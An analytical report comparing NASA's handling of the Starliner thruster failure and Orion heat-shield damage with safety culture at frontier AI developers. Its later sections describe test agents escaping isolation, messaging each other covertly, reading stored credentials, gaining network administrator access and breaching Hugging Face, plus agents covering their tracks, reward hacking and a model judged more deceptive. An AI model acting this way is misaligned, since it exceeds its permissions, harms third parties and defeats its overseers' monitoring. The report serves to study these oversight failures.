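NASA calls its most serious accidents and failures Type A mishaps. An event qualifies if it causes at least $2 million in direct damage or if a crewed vehicle unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Starliner lost full control on June 6, and its problems eventually cost NASA about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold. NASA did not declare a mishap, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, and let the program investigate itself.

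A Type A mishap can be less dramatic than it sounds. NASA had recently used the label for an accident in which a research plane landed in Houston with its wheels up and nobody was hurt. But the label triggers an independent investigation, and Starliner's did not begin until eight months after the thrusters failed. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought the delay in declaring a mishap had also hurt the mission. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said that a prompt declaration after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home.

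Isaacman declared the Type A mishap when he released the report. He stressed that he was not comparing the flight to the loss of Challenger or Columbia.

### How a poor process reached a sound decision

If anything, the failed capsule thruster and the missing backup make NASA's decision to bring Starliner home empty look better. But the investigation shows that the decision was poor evidence of healthy habits at NASA, since the people who made it had been working with tired staff, partisan presentations and confusion about who was in charge.

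NASA probably got the decision right mainly because of its circumstances. The thrusters had failed visibly, so nobody could dismiss the problem as a maintenance issue. The crew could return on Dragon instead, so NASA gave up little by being cautious. The final vote also included organizations outside the program, whose standing did not depend on Starliner's success the way its managers' standing did. The post-Columbia reforms deserve some credit for that last advantage.

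None of this had helped much before the launch. NASA accepted the thrusters in June 2024 based on a case that, according to the investigators, misstated how serious the heat problem was. As with the 2013 spacesuit leak, NASA's rules for handling disagreement were little use once a program had explained the danger away.

This is also a reason not to judge an organization by its most visible decision. NASA would have seemed in good shape to someone who looked only at the August vote, but the thruster records from 2019 and 2022 were cause for worry two years before the crew launched.

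### Plans to fly again

Boeing did not dispute the report. It thanked NASA for the investigation and said that since the flight it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes". It also said it remained committed to NASA's plan for two providers.

Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" in February but would not say what it meant for particular managers. In June, Kent Rominger of the safety panel reported that both NASA and Boeing had made leadership changes. The Commercial Crew Program had clarified who does what during a mission, and Boeing's mission managers now worked directly with NASA's. A new team would make sure the propulsion system had a full requalification plan. Six of the flight's 28 anomalies were still open, and thruster overheating remained one of the obstacles to another launch.

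NASA and Boeing announced their next steps on September 28, 2026. According to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*, Starliner will first fly to the station without a crew, and controllers will deliberately stress its thrusters. If that flight goes well, Woody Hoburg will command a crewed flight in mid-2028. Boeing has changed the service module to keep the thrusters cooler and is adding a faster data recorder, which should make failures harder to mistake for sensor faults. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) adds that Boeing will flush leftover propellant from the system to prevent corrosion, the suspected cause of the capsule thruster's failure.

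The uncrewed flight may not test everything the astronauts will depend on. dpa-AFX's *NASA Adds 2 Starliner Commercial Crew Missions* reports that the flight will test the changes meant to control heat, but describes the redesigned thruster valves as a modification for certification and later crewed flights. If the new valves aren't ready for the uncrewed flight, the first crew to use them will rely on ground tests, which will have to reproduce the heat of a real mission far better than the earlier ones did.

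NASA also still wants two providers, and its reasons have become stronger. SpaceX plans to phase out Dragon, and NASA hopes to use Starliner for trips to commercial space stations after it retires the International Space Station around 2030. NASA cut Boeing's contract from six flights to four in 2025, but it now intends to buy the other two and will spend about $359 million on fixing Starliner and certifying a new rocket to launch it. There are good arguments for keeping two providers, since Wilmore and Williams needed a second spacecraft to get home. But the managers who next decide whether Starliner is ready will know how much NASA wants them to approve it.

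Isaacman has said that no crew will fly until engineers understand the technical causes and have fully qualified the propulsion system. He said in February that he did not want to keep setting launch dates that NASA could not meet. At the time, the uncrewed flight was due no earlier than April 2026. Emily B (2026) reported in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that by late October Boeing had fully assembled the spacecraft and the launch was scheduled for January 2027.

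## Orion's heat shield and the Artemis test sequence, 2022–2026

The Orion capsule carries astronauts to the Moon and back for NASA's Artemis program. Unlike Starliner, it had no substitute that could bring its crew home. Its heat shield lost chunks of material on an uncrewed trip around the Moon in 2022, and the capsule for the first crewed trip already had the same kind of shield attached. In December 2024 NASA announced that it would keep the existing shield but change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Four astronauts returned safely with that shield in April 2026.

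This decision looks a lot like the foam decisions before Columbia, when managers also kept flying with damage that an earlier flight had survived. This time, though, NASA had spent two years finding out why the shield cracked. People still disagree about whether NASA had learned enough and whether it listened properly to those who thought it needed to learn more.

### From honeycomb to blocks

Orion returns from the Moon at nearly 25,000 miles per hour, about 40 percent faster than a Dragon returning from the space station, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). Each pound of the capsule therefore has about twice as much energy to lose, and the shield reaches nearly 5,000°F.

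The shield's outer material, Avcoat, protects the capsule by burning away. It is made of silica fibers in a polymer resin. As the resin heats up, it breaks down into gas and leaves a layer of char. The gas is supposed to escape through the char, which slowly wears off and takes heat with it.

Apollo's capsules also used Avcoat, packed into a honeycomb. NASA built Orion's shield the same way for an uncrewed test in Earth orbit in 2014, but the honeycomb was slow to make and hard to reproduce. Wattles reports in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* that NASA decided in 2015 to switch to large blocks of Avcoat, which were easier to produce, test and install. Pam Melroy, a former deputy administrator of NASA, said the change was "really all about producibility".

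NASA also had a technical reason. The 2014 shield had cracked along its seams during manufacturing, and its Avcoat had cured unevenly and was weaker than expected. NASA considered the shield "marginally acceptable" for that flight and probably unusable for a return from the Moon. The Space Review points out that the shield performed well in 2014, but that return was slower than the one it was designed for.

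Charles Camarda, the heat-shield engineer and former astronaut whom Johnson Space Center removed as head of engineering in 2006, gives a less flattering history. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) writes that Apollo's engineers chose the honeycomb because they knew that blocks would crack and that the honeycomb's cell walls would stop a crack from spreading. He also says that engineers at Johnson filed a formal dissent against the switch to blocks and that the program dismissed it. If he is right, NASA gave up this protection even though some of its own staff understood its purpose.

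### The damage on Artemis I

Artemis I took Orion around the Moon without a crew, and the capsule splashed down on December 11, 2022. Before the landing, NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion's Heat Shield Ready* described certifying the heat shield for astronauts as one of the mission's main goals. After the landing, inspectors found more than 100 places where charred material had cracked and broken off instead of wearing away. The cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, and a crew would have been safe.

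In March 2023 Howard Hu, the Orion program manager, told reporters that Orion's heat shield still had a significant amount of margin. Nobody yet knew why the shield had cracked, so he could not know how much worse the damage might be on another flight. Shuttle booster managers had made the same kind of claim about the O-rings before the Challenger accident.

In May 2024, NASA's Office of Inspector General published the first pictures of the damage that the public had seen. The office judged the shield's behavior a significant risk to future crews, partly because the fragments could have damaged a parachute. NASA's engineers had made Avcoat lose char in ground tests but could not reproduce exactly what had happened in flight, and senior leaders admitted that they might never find a definitive cause. The office warned that a new path through the atmosphere could worsen the cracking or cause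 a new failure. It recommended that NASA make sure it understood the cause before launching a crew, and NASA agreed.

Three of the four bolts that join the capsule to its service module had also melted more than expected, and engineers found an error in the model they had used to predict the melting. Enough melting could let hot gas in behind the shield and break up the capsule. For the crewed flight, NASA modified the bolts slightly and packed more protective material around them.

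### How the gas got trapped

Seven months after the Inspector General's report, NASA announced that it had found the cause. Artemis I had used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, rises out of it and then re-enters to land. A skip lets Orion fly farther before landing, which gives NASA more choice of landing sites.

Between the two dips, heating on the outside of the shield decreased, but heat already absorbed by the Avcoat kept turning resin into gas. Char forms quickly under intense heating and is porous enough to let the gas out. During the skip, the heating was gentler, so char formed more slowly while the resin kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough for the gas to escape, so pressure built up until the material cracked and pieces of char came off.

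Before the flight, engineers had tried to simulate a skip entry on the ground, but they used much higher heating rates than Orion encountered. The extra heat produced porous char, which prevented the problem, so the seemingly tougher test didn't reveal it. NASA made a similar mistake with the launch tower. It had concentrated its acoustic tests on frequencies above 150 hertz, but the vibrations that burst open the tower's electrical cabinets were between 6 and 8 hertz.

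To find the cause, NASA took about 200 samples from the returned shield and ran 121 heating tests in eight campaigns. After NASA improved a test facility at its Ames Research Center to match the gentler heating of the flight, the Avcoat cracked there too. The returned shield provided even better evidence, because the few areas that NASA had identified before the flight as more permeable went through the same entry without cracking or losing char.

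### The decision to fly the same shield

NASA decided to keep the shield and shorten the distance Orion could travel between entering the atmosphere and splashing down. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Rick Henfling, the entry flight director, described the new path as a shorter skip. NASA engineers later said it had no skip at all. Either way, the Avcoat would spend much less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas.

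A new shield would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more, according to CBS News' *As Artemis II heads back to Earth, crew stakes their lives*. NASA also argued that changing how it made the blocks would introduce new uncertainties. That was a fair point, because the switch from honeycomb to blocks had already done so. Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer outside NASA, told Scientific American that making a proven material in a slightly different way had made new risks possible.

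An independent team led by Paul Hill reviewed the investigation for three months in 2024 and agreed with NASA about the cause. Hill was the lead flight director for the first Shuttle flight after the Columbia accident and sat on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. He told The Planetary Society, in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that the mission would be as safe as it had ever been, "if not safer".

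Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on Hill's team, supported the flight with more reservations. He told Wattles that "this is a deviant heat shield" and not one NASA would want to give its astronauts. But he thought that NASA understood the problem, and that every flight takes off with some lingering doubt.

### The case against flying

Camarda wanted NASA to fly the mission without a crew. Dan Rasky, who had developed another heat-shield material at NASA, publicly joined him in January 2026. Camarda said Rasky waited until he had retired because NASA employees were afraid to speak.

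Camarda's technical objections were serious. NASA used a simple model, the Crack Indicator Tool, to judge whether Avcoat would crack, and engineers had calibrated it on samples four to six inches wide. The shield is 16.5 feet across and curved, and it has to withstand vibration and air pressure as well as heat. Avcoat's permeability could also vary by a factor of 1,000 or more within one block, which made the gas pressure very hard to calculate. Even a much more detailed model, built by a retired NASA researcher, could not predict when pieces would break off.

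NASA had partial answers to these points. Some of its tests used full-size blocks, and it did not need to predict how a crack would grow if it could avoid the conditions in which cracks started. But Camarda also questioned NASA's explanation of the cause. He had seen a NASA chart showing that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces came off during the first dip, before the skip. If trapped gas during the skip was only part of the explanation, a new reentry path might not help much.

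He also found that Avcoat had cracked and shed material in a heating test in 2019, three years before Artemis I. When he raised this at NASA headquarters, Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, replied that "Hindsight is 20/20." The test result was a warning of the same failure that followed, and engineers apparently had not explained it before the flight, although the importance of one odd result among a thousand tests may be clear only in hindsight.

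The meeting at headquarters took place on January 8, 2026, a few weeks after Jared Isaacman became administrator. He invited Camarda and two reporters to hear the evidence. Camarda had one day to read hundreds of pages beforehand. According to Camarda, Isaacman opened by saying the decision to fly a crew was final, and Camarda never got to present his own case. Neither Hill's team nor the NASA Engineering and Safety Center presented its findings. Antena 3's *Un fost astronaut NASA avertizează că scutul termic din misiunea Artemis II* reported that Isaacman said that month he had full confidence in the shield because of the rigorous analysis behind it.

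Camarda is a partisan and sometimes careless witness. He writes that the foam that hit Columbia was 6,000 times larger than the pieces in earlier tests, but the Columbia board gave figures of 640 and 400. He also claims that Hill's team had no money for its own tests, and that Hill told its members early on that their report would contain no dissenting opinions. If he is right, the team's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

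### Was this the foam again?

NASA tested Orion's heat shield far better than it had tested the Shuttle's foam, which managers had accepted without proper tests. Orion's engineers reproduced the cracking, explained why earlier tests had missed it, and changed the conditions that seemed to cause it. NASA did not treat Artemis I's safe landing as a reason to fly the same path again, as an organization that was simply getting used to damage would have.

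The evidence on margins is less clear. NASA paid particular attention to worst-case scenarios, according to National Geographic, but the worst case is hard to choose for a material that cracks when the heating is gentler. At the January meeting, the leader of the shield investigation described a test in which engineers put a torch to the structure behind the Avcoat to see how it might hold up if the shield failed there. Camarda dismissed the test as desperate. The engineers were at least trying to find out what would happen if the main argument was wrong, which Columbia's managers never did, although the structure they tested wasn't designed as a second heat shield.

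NASA did worst at handling dissent. In 2006, Griffin heard the two dissenters before he decided to launch the Shuttle. Camarda was an outsider with no vote, and by his account he got a hearing only after the Orion decision. NASA had good test results, so it is hard to see why it would not let its best-known critic spend half an hour challenging them before it decided. NASA also withheld almost all of the review team's report from the public, so other specialists could not check the team's reasoning.

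NASA could have settled much of the argument by flying the new path without a crew first. That would have used up a rocket and probably delayed the first crewed flight by years, which were real reasons not to do it. Live Science's *There's an issue with the Artemis II heat shield* reported that, while the crew was on its way home, Isaacman said that changing the path to suit the shield "is not the right way to do things long term" and that there was no plan B.

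### Nine places instead of 103

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, with Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and the Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen, and splashed down off California on April 10. Divers photographed the shield in the water, and the first inspections found much less damage than on Artemis I. In October, NASA (2026) reported nine places where char had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and attributed the reduction to the shorter path. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) adds that inspectors found no overheating around the hatch, windows or thrusters. Engineers have been cutting samples from the shield and X-raying it since August.

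The result strongly supports NASA's explanation, because NASA had predicted it. Camarda had written that changing the path would do little to stop pieces from breaking off. If the losses of the first dip had happened again, and if they made up 40 to 45 percent of the damaged places, inspectors should have found about 41 to 46 damaged places, but they found nine. This comparison is rough, since Camarda's percentage was for medium and large pieces and the new path may have changed the early heating too. Two flights are also a small sample. Still, a drop in damage of more than 90 percent would be quite a coincidence if the path had nothing to do with it.

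The crew's survival is much weaker evidence that the decision was a good one. Even with Artemis I included, two safe returns rule out only loss rates above about 78 percent.

The landing also can't show whether NASA handled the disagreement properly, because the capsule would have come back in the same condition whether Isaacman had given Camarda a full hearing or refused to meet him. The next dissenter may be right, and managers who remember Artemis II mainly as the time the critics were wrong will be less inclined to listen.

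### An extra test before the landing

When NASA's Inspector General reported in 2024, the agency planned only one crewed test, Artemis II, before attempting a Moon landing on Artemis III. Artemis III would have been the first mission on which a crew docked Orion with a lander, boarded it, and flew it down to the surface. Early in 2026, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that NASA was combining too many first-time risks in one mission. If something went wrong, the crew could be days from Earth in a lander that no astronaut had flown.

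In late February NASA turned Artemis III into a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the Moon landing to Artemis IV, in 2028. According to NASA (2026), Blue Origin will first launch a test version of its Blue Moon lander, and four astronauts in Orion will dock with it. SpaceX will then launch a test version of its Starship lander, and Orion will leave Blue Moon and dock with Starship. The mission should last 14 days.

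This is much closer to how NASA prepared for the Apollo landings, when each crewed flight added something new. It also addresses a weakness the Shuttle never overcame, because if a docking fails in Earth orbit, the astronauts can be home within hours. The panel's warning may not have been NASA's only reason for the change, since both companies were still developing their landers.

On October 23 officials said that Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026), but they gave no firm date (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). In November Isaacman told an interviewer that he cared less at this stage about whether the landers were ready than about launching a big rocket at least once a year (Infobae, *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia*, 2026).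 Frequent flights would give NASA's teams the practice they have lacked. But a promise to launch every year also creates schedule pressure, and NASA's leaders now talk of urgency because other countries are heading for the Moon.

The extra flight will not fully test the new heat shield. OKdiario's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) reports that Artemis III's Orion already has a shield made of more permeable Avcoat. But the capsule will return from Earth orbit, with about half as much energy per pound as one returning from the Moon. Under the current plan, the Artemis IV crew, returning from the Moon landing, will be the first people to rely on the new shield at lunar-return speed.

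## Do frontier AI developers show the same patterns? The evidence to late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In May, some of OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving. People had been comparing AI developers with NASA for years by then, but they had few records from inside the companies to test the comparison.

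Four of the faults that the Columbia board found at NASA are specific enough to look for elsewhere. Managers took past success as proof of safety, schedules discouraged people from stopping to investigate, safety staff depended on the program they were checking, and concerns did not reach the people making decisions. At OpenAI there is good evidence of the fourth fault, some of the second and third, and little of the first. Much less is public about the other companies.

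### How writers on AI took up NASA's accidents

Dietterich argued in 2018 that people and AI systems should together form an HRO, but he was writing mainly about organizations that use AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) covers the companies that build it. It discusses Challenger and treats organizational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophe. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger borrowed Vaughan's term for an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies were coming to trust the output of unreliable models because no serious attack had happened yet.

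Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use Challenger as an example, along with Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. Their main complaint is that developers test the model, which is one component, when safety depends on the whole organization around it. One of their examples is a program that chose which patients should get extra medical care. Its developers wanted to avoid racial bias, but they used past spending on care to measure how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend less on the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs even though it worked as its designers had specified.

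The paper says that rushed work, weak internal controls and a dislike of bad news are common in the technology industry, and that people who work there will recognize them. That may well be true, but the paper doesn't measure how common these habits are, and a set of disasters can't show how many companies have them and come to no harm. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss worry about catastrophes caused by AI itself as a distraction, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues study Challenger because of that worry. The July incident offers some support for both views. The agents did things that nobody had asked for, but they had the opportunity because of how OpenAI set up and monitored its tests.

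### What OpenAI's staff saw

Like the Apollo 1 fire, the incident happened during a test. To measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of what followed. The company had meant to keep these agents offline and isolated from one another, but in May they found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

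The table combines OpenAI's account with two news reports on the company's longer technical report: Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the shared messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July 5 incident remain unaware of the messages |
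| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the messages | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The security team repairs and rebuilds the service, and evaluations resume |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
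| July 19 | Another alert flags unusual activity | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations, identifies its own agents on July 20 and says so publicly on July 21 |

The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios reports that they also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, so the incident was closer to Starliner's loss of control than to the loss of a Shuttle.

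OpenAI could have anticipated one of the causes, because a search of earlier test results would have shown which tasks its models had never solved. There were 198 such tasks among the 898 in the main test, and some may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with a large allowance for reasoning rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI worked this out during its investigation.

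### Past success as proof of safety

Before Challenger, managers cited safe flights as a reason to fly again. Nobody has shown that an OpenAI manager made a similar argument, for example that agents had strayed before without doing harm. The closest parallel is OpenAI's restart in early July. The company rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, and by July 8 agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. NASA made a similar mistake in 2013, when it sent a leaking spacesuit out again without testing its explanation for the leak. OpenAI's team did more than NASA had, closing a known weakness and removing exposed credentials, but it was responding to an outage and did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

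OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes counted the wrong things as successes. Models learned to probe the systems around them when their proper tools did not work, and some were rewarded for answers they got this way. NASA had likewise counted Shuttle flights as successes even when hot gas had damaged the seals.

David Robinson made a broader version of the charge when he resigned from OpenAI and wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, that "the time for trial and error is over." He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he blamed "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening its safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that they were getting bigger as models became more capable.

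The newsletter thezvi collected some of the replies. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called iterative deployment "a massive success" and said that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment will have taught people that too. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from use what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up the release without teaching anyone much.

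Brundage's distinction applies to NASA too, which could learn some things only by flying but did not need another flight to learn that cold rubber seals slowly. It also shows how much evidence is missing from the case against OpenAI. To show that the company mistook a good record for proof of safety, a critic would need to know which flaws it had identified before a particular release and why it accepted them. Robinson may know this, but the published extracts from his essay describe habits rather than specific decisions.

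### Schedule pressure

Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. Nuclear plants and airports are both close to the Berkeley group's original cases.

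Other employees have left with similar complaints, among them Jacob Coxon, who publicly warned in September about the pace of AI development. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of a company's staff, and Robinson had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his own. But Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist that summer, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said Robinson had not come to the work with fixed opinions about human extinction. No company has published anything like NASA's 2004 culture survey, which had weaknesses but did cover current employees.

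The commercial pressure is easier to document. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays figures putting OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. NASA's managers had to satisfy Congress but never faced a rival that could overtake them within five months.

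Competition also affected written commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company can argue that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also changed the rule openly, whereas the Shuttle's booster managers kept their launch constraint and repeatedly waived it. However, a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a company behind its competitors, and the new policy gives Anthropic a reason to continue in that situation.

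However, companies did pause some training in 2026. OpenAI did so for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security controls will add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training, which is a continuing expense. By comparison, outside experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, or one to three hours of the company's revenue. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced another pause in late September after agents had probed government websites. Anthropic said in August that it had halted some of its riskier training for several weeks.

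These pauses show that the companies can stop when a danger has become obvious. NASA could do that too, but it kept flying the shuttle despite repeated foam loss. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If the company would have slowed down anyway, the pause is stronger evidence of good safety habits, but outsiders cannot check whether it would have.

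OpenAI's decision in late September to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, reportedly said that the model had done poorly on tests of whether it followed its developers' intentions, and that it was more deceptive. OpenAI acted on its own test results before release, as Thiokol's engineers had wanted NASA to do before launching Challenger. It released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after canceling Astra, so it still had a new product. NASA had a similar advantage with Starliner because it could use Dragon instead.

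Replying to Robinson, OpenAI said it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". It also said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, which the canceled release supports. The claim about safe management is hard to reconcile with the events of July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network.

### Safety staff and the people they check

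The Columbia board wanted NASA's safety staff to have their own funding and authority. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and for designing ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company described the change as streamlining before the share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

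The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Both say that senior people handle separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Constantin thought this left no single team with the whole picture. The Columbia board had a similar complaint about how NASA handled the foam. But specialists who work inside the research teams may learn of problems sooner, which is also an argument for basing NASA's technical authorities at its field centers. The dispute did not settle whether the people doing the team's work can block a release, or whose budget pays them. Both questions matter more than whether the team still exists.

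OpenAI's safety staff has also changed. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety leader, left over the summer. Around the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. That may be the whole explanation, but outsiders can't confirm it. The dismissals may make colleagues more cautious about what they say, as Charles Camarda's removal at NASA in 2006 may have.

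OpenAI did bring in outsiders. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review of the incident. OpenAI also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. The researchers received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and published a 91-page report. METR thanked OpenAI and said the access "sets an excellent precedent".

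But OpenAI set the terms. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the researchers could read the records only in the company's offices, where they spent six days. They learned how the agents had organized themselves only on the last day. With so little time, they used AI models to help read the records, and Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found them "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. A footnote in the report said that the researchers' work depended on "strong working relationships with companies". These reviewers depend on the developers for access, much as NASA's safety officers depended on the Shuttle program for money.

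Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that reviewers get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though those industries also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that it had supported publication and would use what it learned to improve later investigations. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI reported fixing them, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

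### Concerns that did not reach decision-makers

The July incident most resembles NASA's accidents in that warnings did not reach the leaders who needed them. Some people at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages in late May, but more than a month later the leaders responding to the outage did not know about them. Similarly, Arnold Aldrich approved Challenger's launch without knowing that Thiokol had objected. Forlini adds that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. According to OpenAI, some people had realized part of what the agents were doing. That is worse for the company than the Indian Express's report that the agents went on for two months without anyone realizing.

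Unlike in the Challenger teleconference, however, no one at OpenAI is known to have asked for the tests to stop and been overruled. The on-call staff in June considered an alert and decided that the evaluation could go on, which is closer to how NASA handled the first spacesuit leak. Appeal procedures would have been of little use, because no one was contesting the decision.

The June alert is also easy to pick out in hindsight. A company that runs thousands of agents probably gets many alerts, and most may be harmless. To judge whether the staff were careless, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had cleared correctly. OpenAI conceded only that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The May observation is harder to excuse, because agents that the company had meant to keep offline were reaching the internet. This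 breached a stated limit, like O-ring erosion beyond the supposed maximum, and the company should have assigned someone to explain it before the tests continued.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded quickly. It told Hugging Face and the public within two days of the July 19 alert, and five weeks later it published the warnings it had missed. NASA, by comparison, took 20 months to call Starliner's loss of control a serious mishap. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" rather than playing it down.

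However, OpenAI had limited METR and Redwood to the events of July 7 to 13. The warnings of May, June and July 5 came before that week, and the worst break-in to OpenAI's own network came after it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought that break-in was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and who failed to tell whom therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

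### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a report on agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information and access to their most capable internal models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or covering their tracks. All four companies therefore had reason to expect more such behavior. The count is little help in judging how common such behavior was, since nobody knows how many times the agents behaved properly.

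In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had also broken into real systems during tests. The July incident therefore looks less peculiar to OpenAI, but these disclosures show little about how warnings were passed along inside the other two companies. Even less is public about Google. thezvi credits Anthropic with working hard at its safety culture, especially among its technical staff, but has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their rivals. The Columbia board had criticized similar pride at NASA. But these are one writer's impressions from conversations, and in most years an outsider would have had a good impression of NASA too.

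OpenAI looks worst partly because it has published the most about its failures and its critics have been the most detailed. Reporting such incidents is still voluntary in the United States, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained after the attack. Ranking the four companies by their known failures would therefore favor whichever had disclosed the least.

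## Which lessons carry over to AI developers, and where the comparison fails

After its accidents, NASA gave authority over waivers to engineers outside a program, let dissenters appeal, and opened its files to outside investigators. For Artemis, it also added a test flight before the Moon landing. In 2026, AI companies began to adopt partial versions of some of these remedies, mostly by inviting outsiders in. How much the remedies can do depends partly on how closely a model resembles a spacecraft, and the two differ in several ways.

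### A technical authority

In an AI company, a technical authority like the one the Columbia board recommended would be responsible for rules such as "agents in this test may not reach the internet". If OpenAI had had such an authority when its staff saw agents break that rule in May 2026, the people running the tests would have needed the authority's written permission to continue.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models act as people intend, joined the committee in September. The committee therefore has both authority and expertise, but it can't look into every odd test result and depends on staff to report them. Michael Griffin was in a similar position at NASA in 2005, when he had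 to notice the danger of ice on the fuel tank himself.

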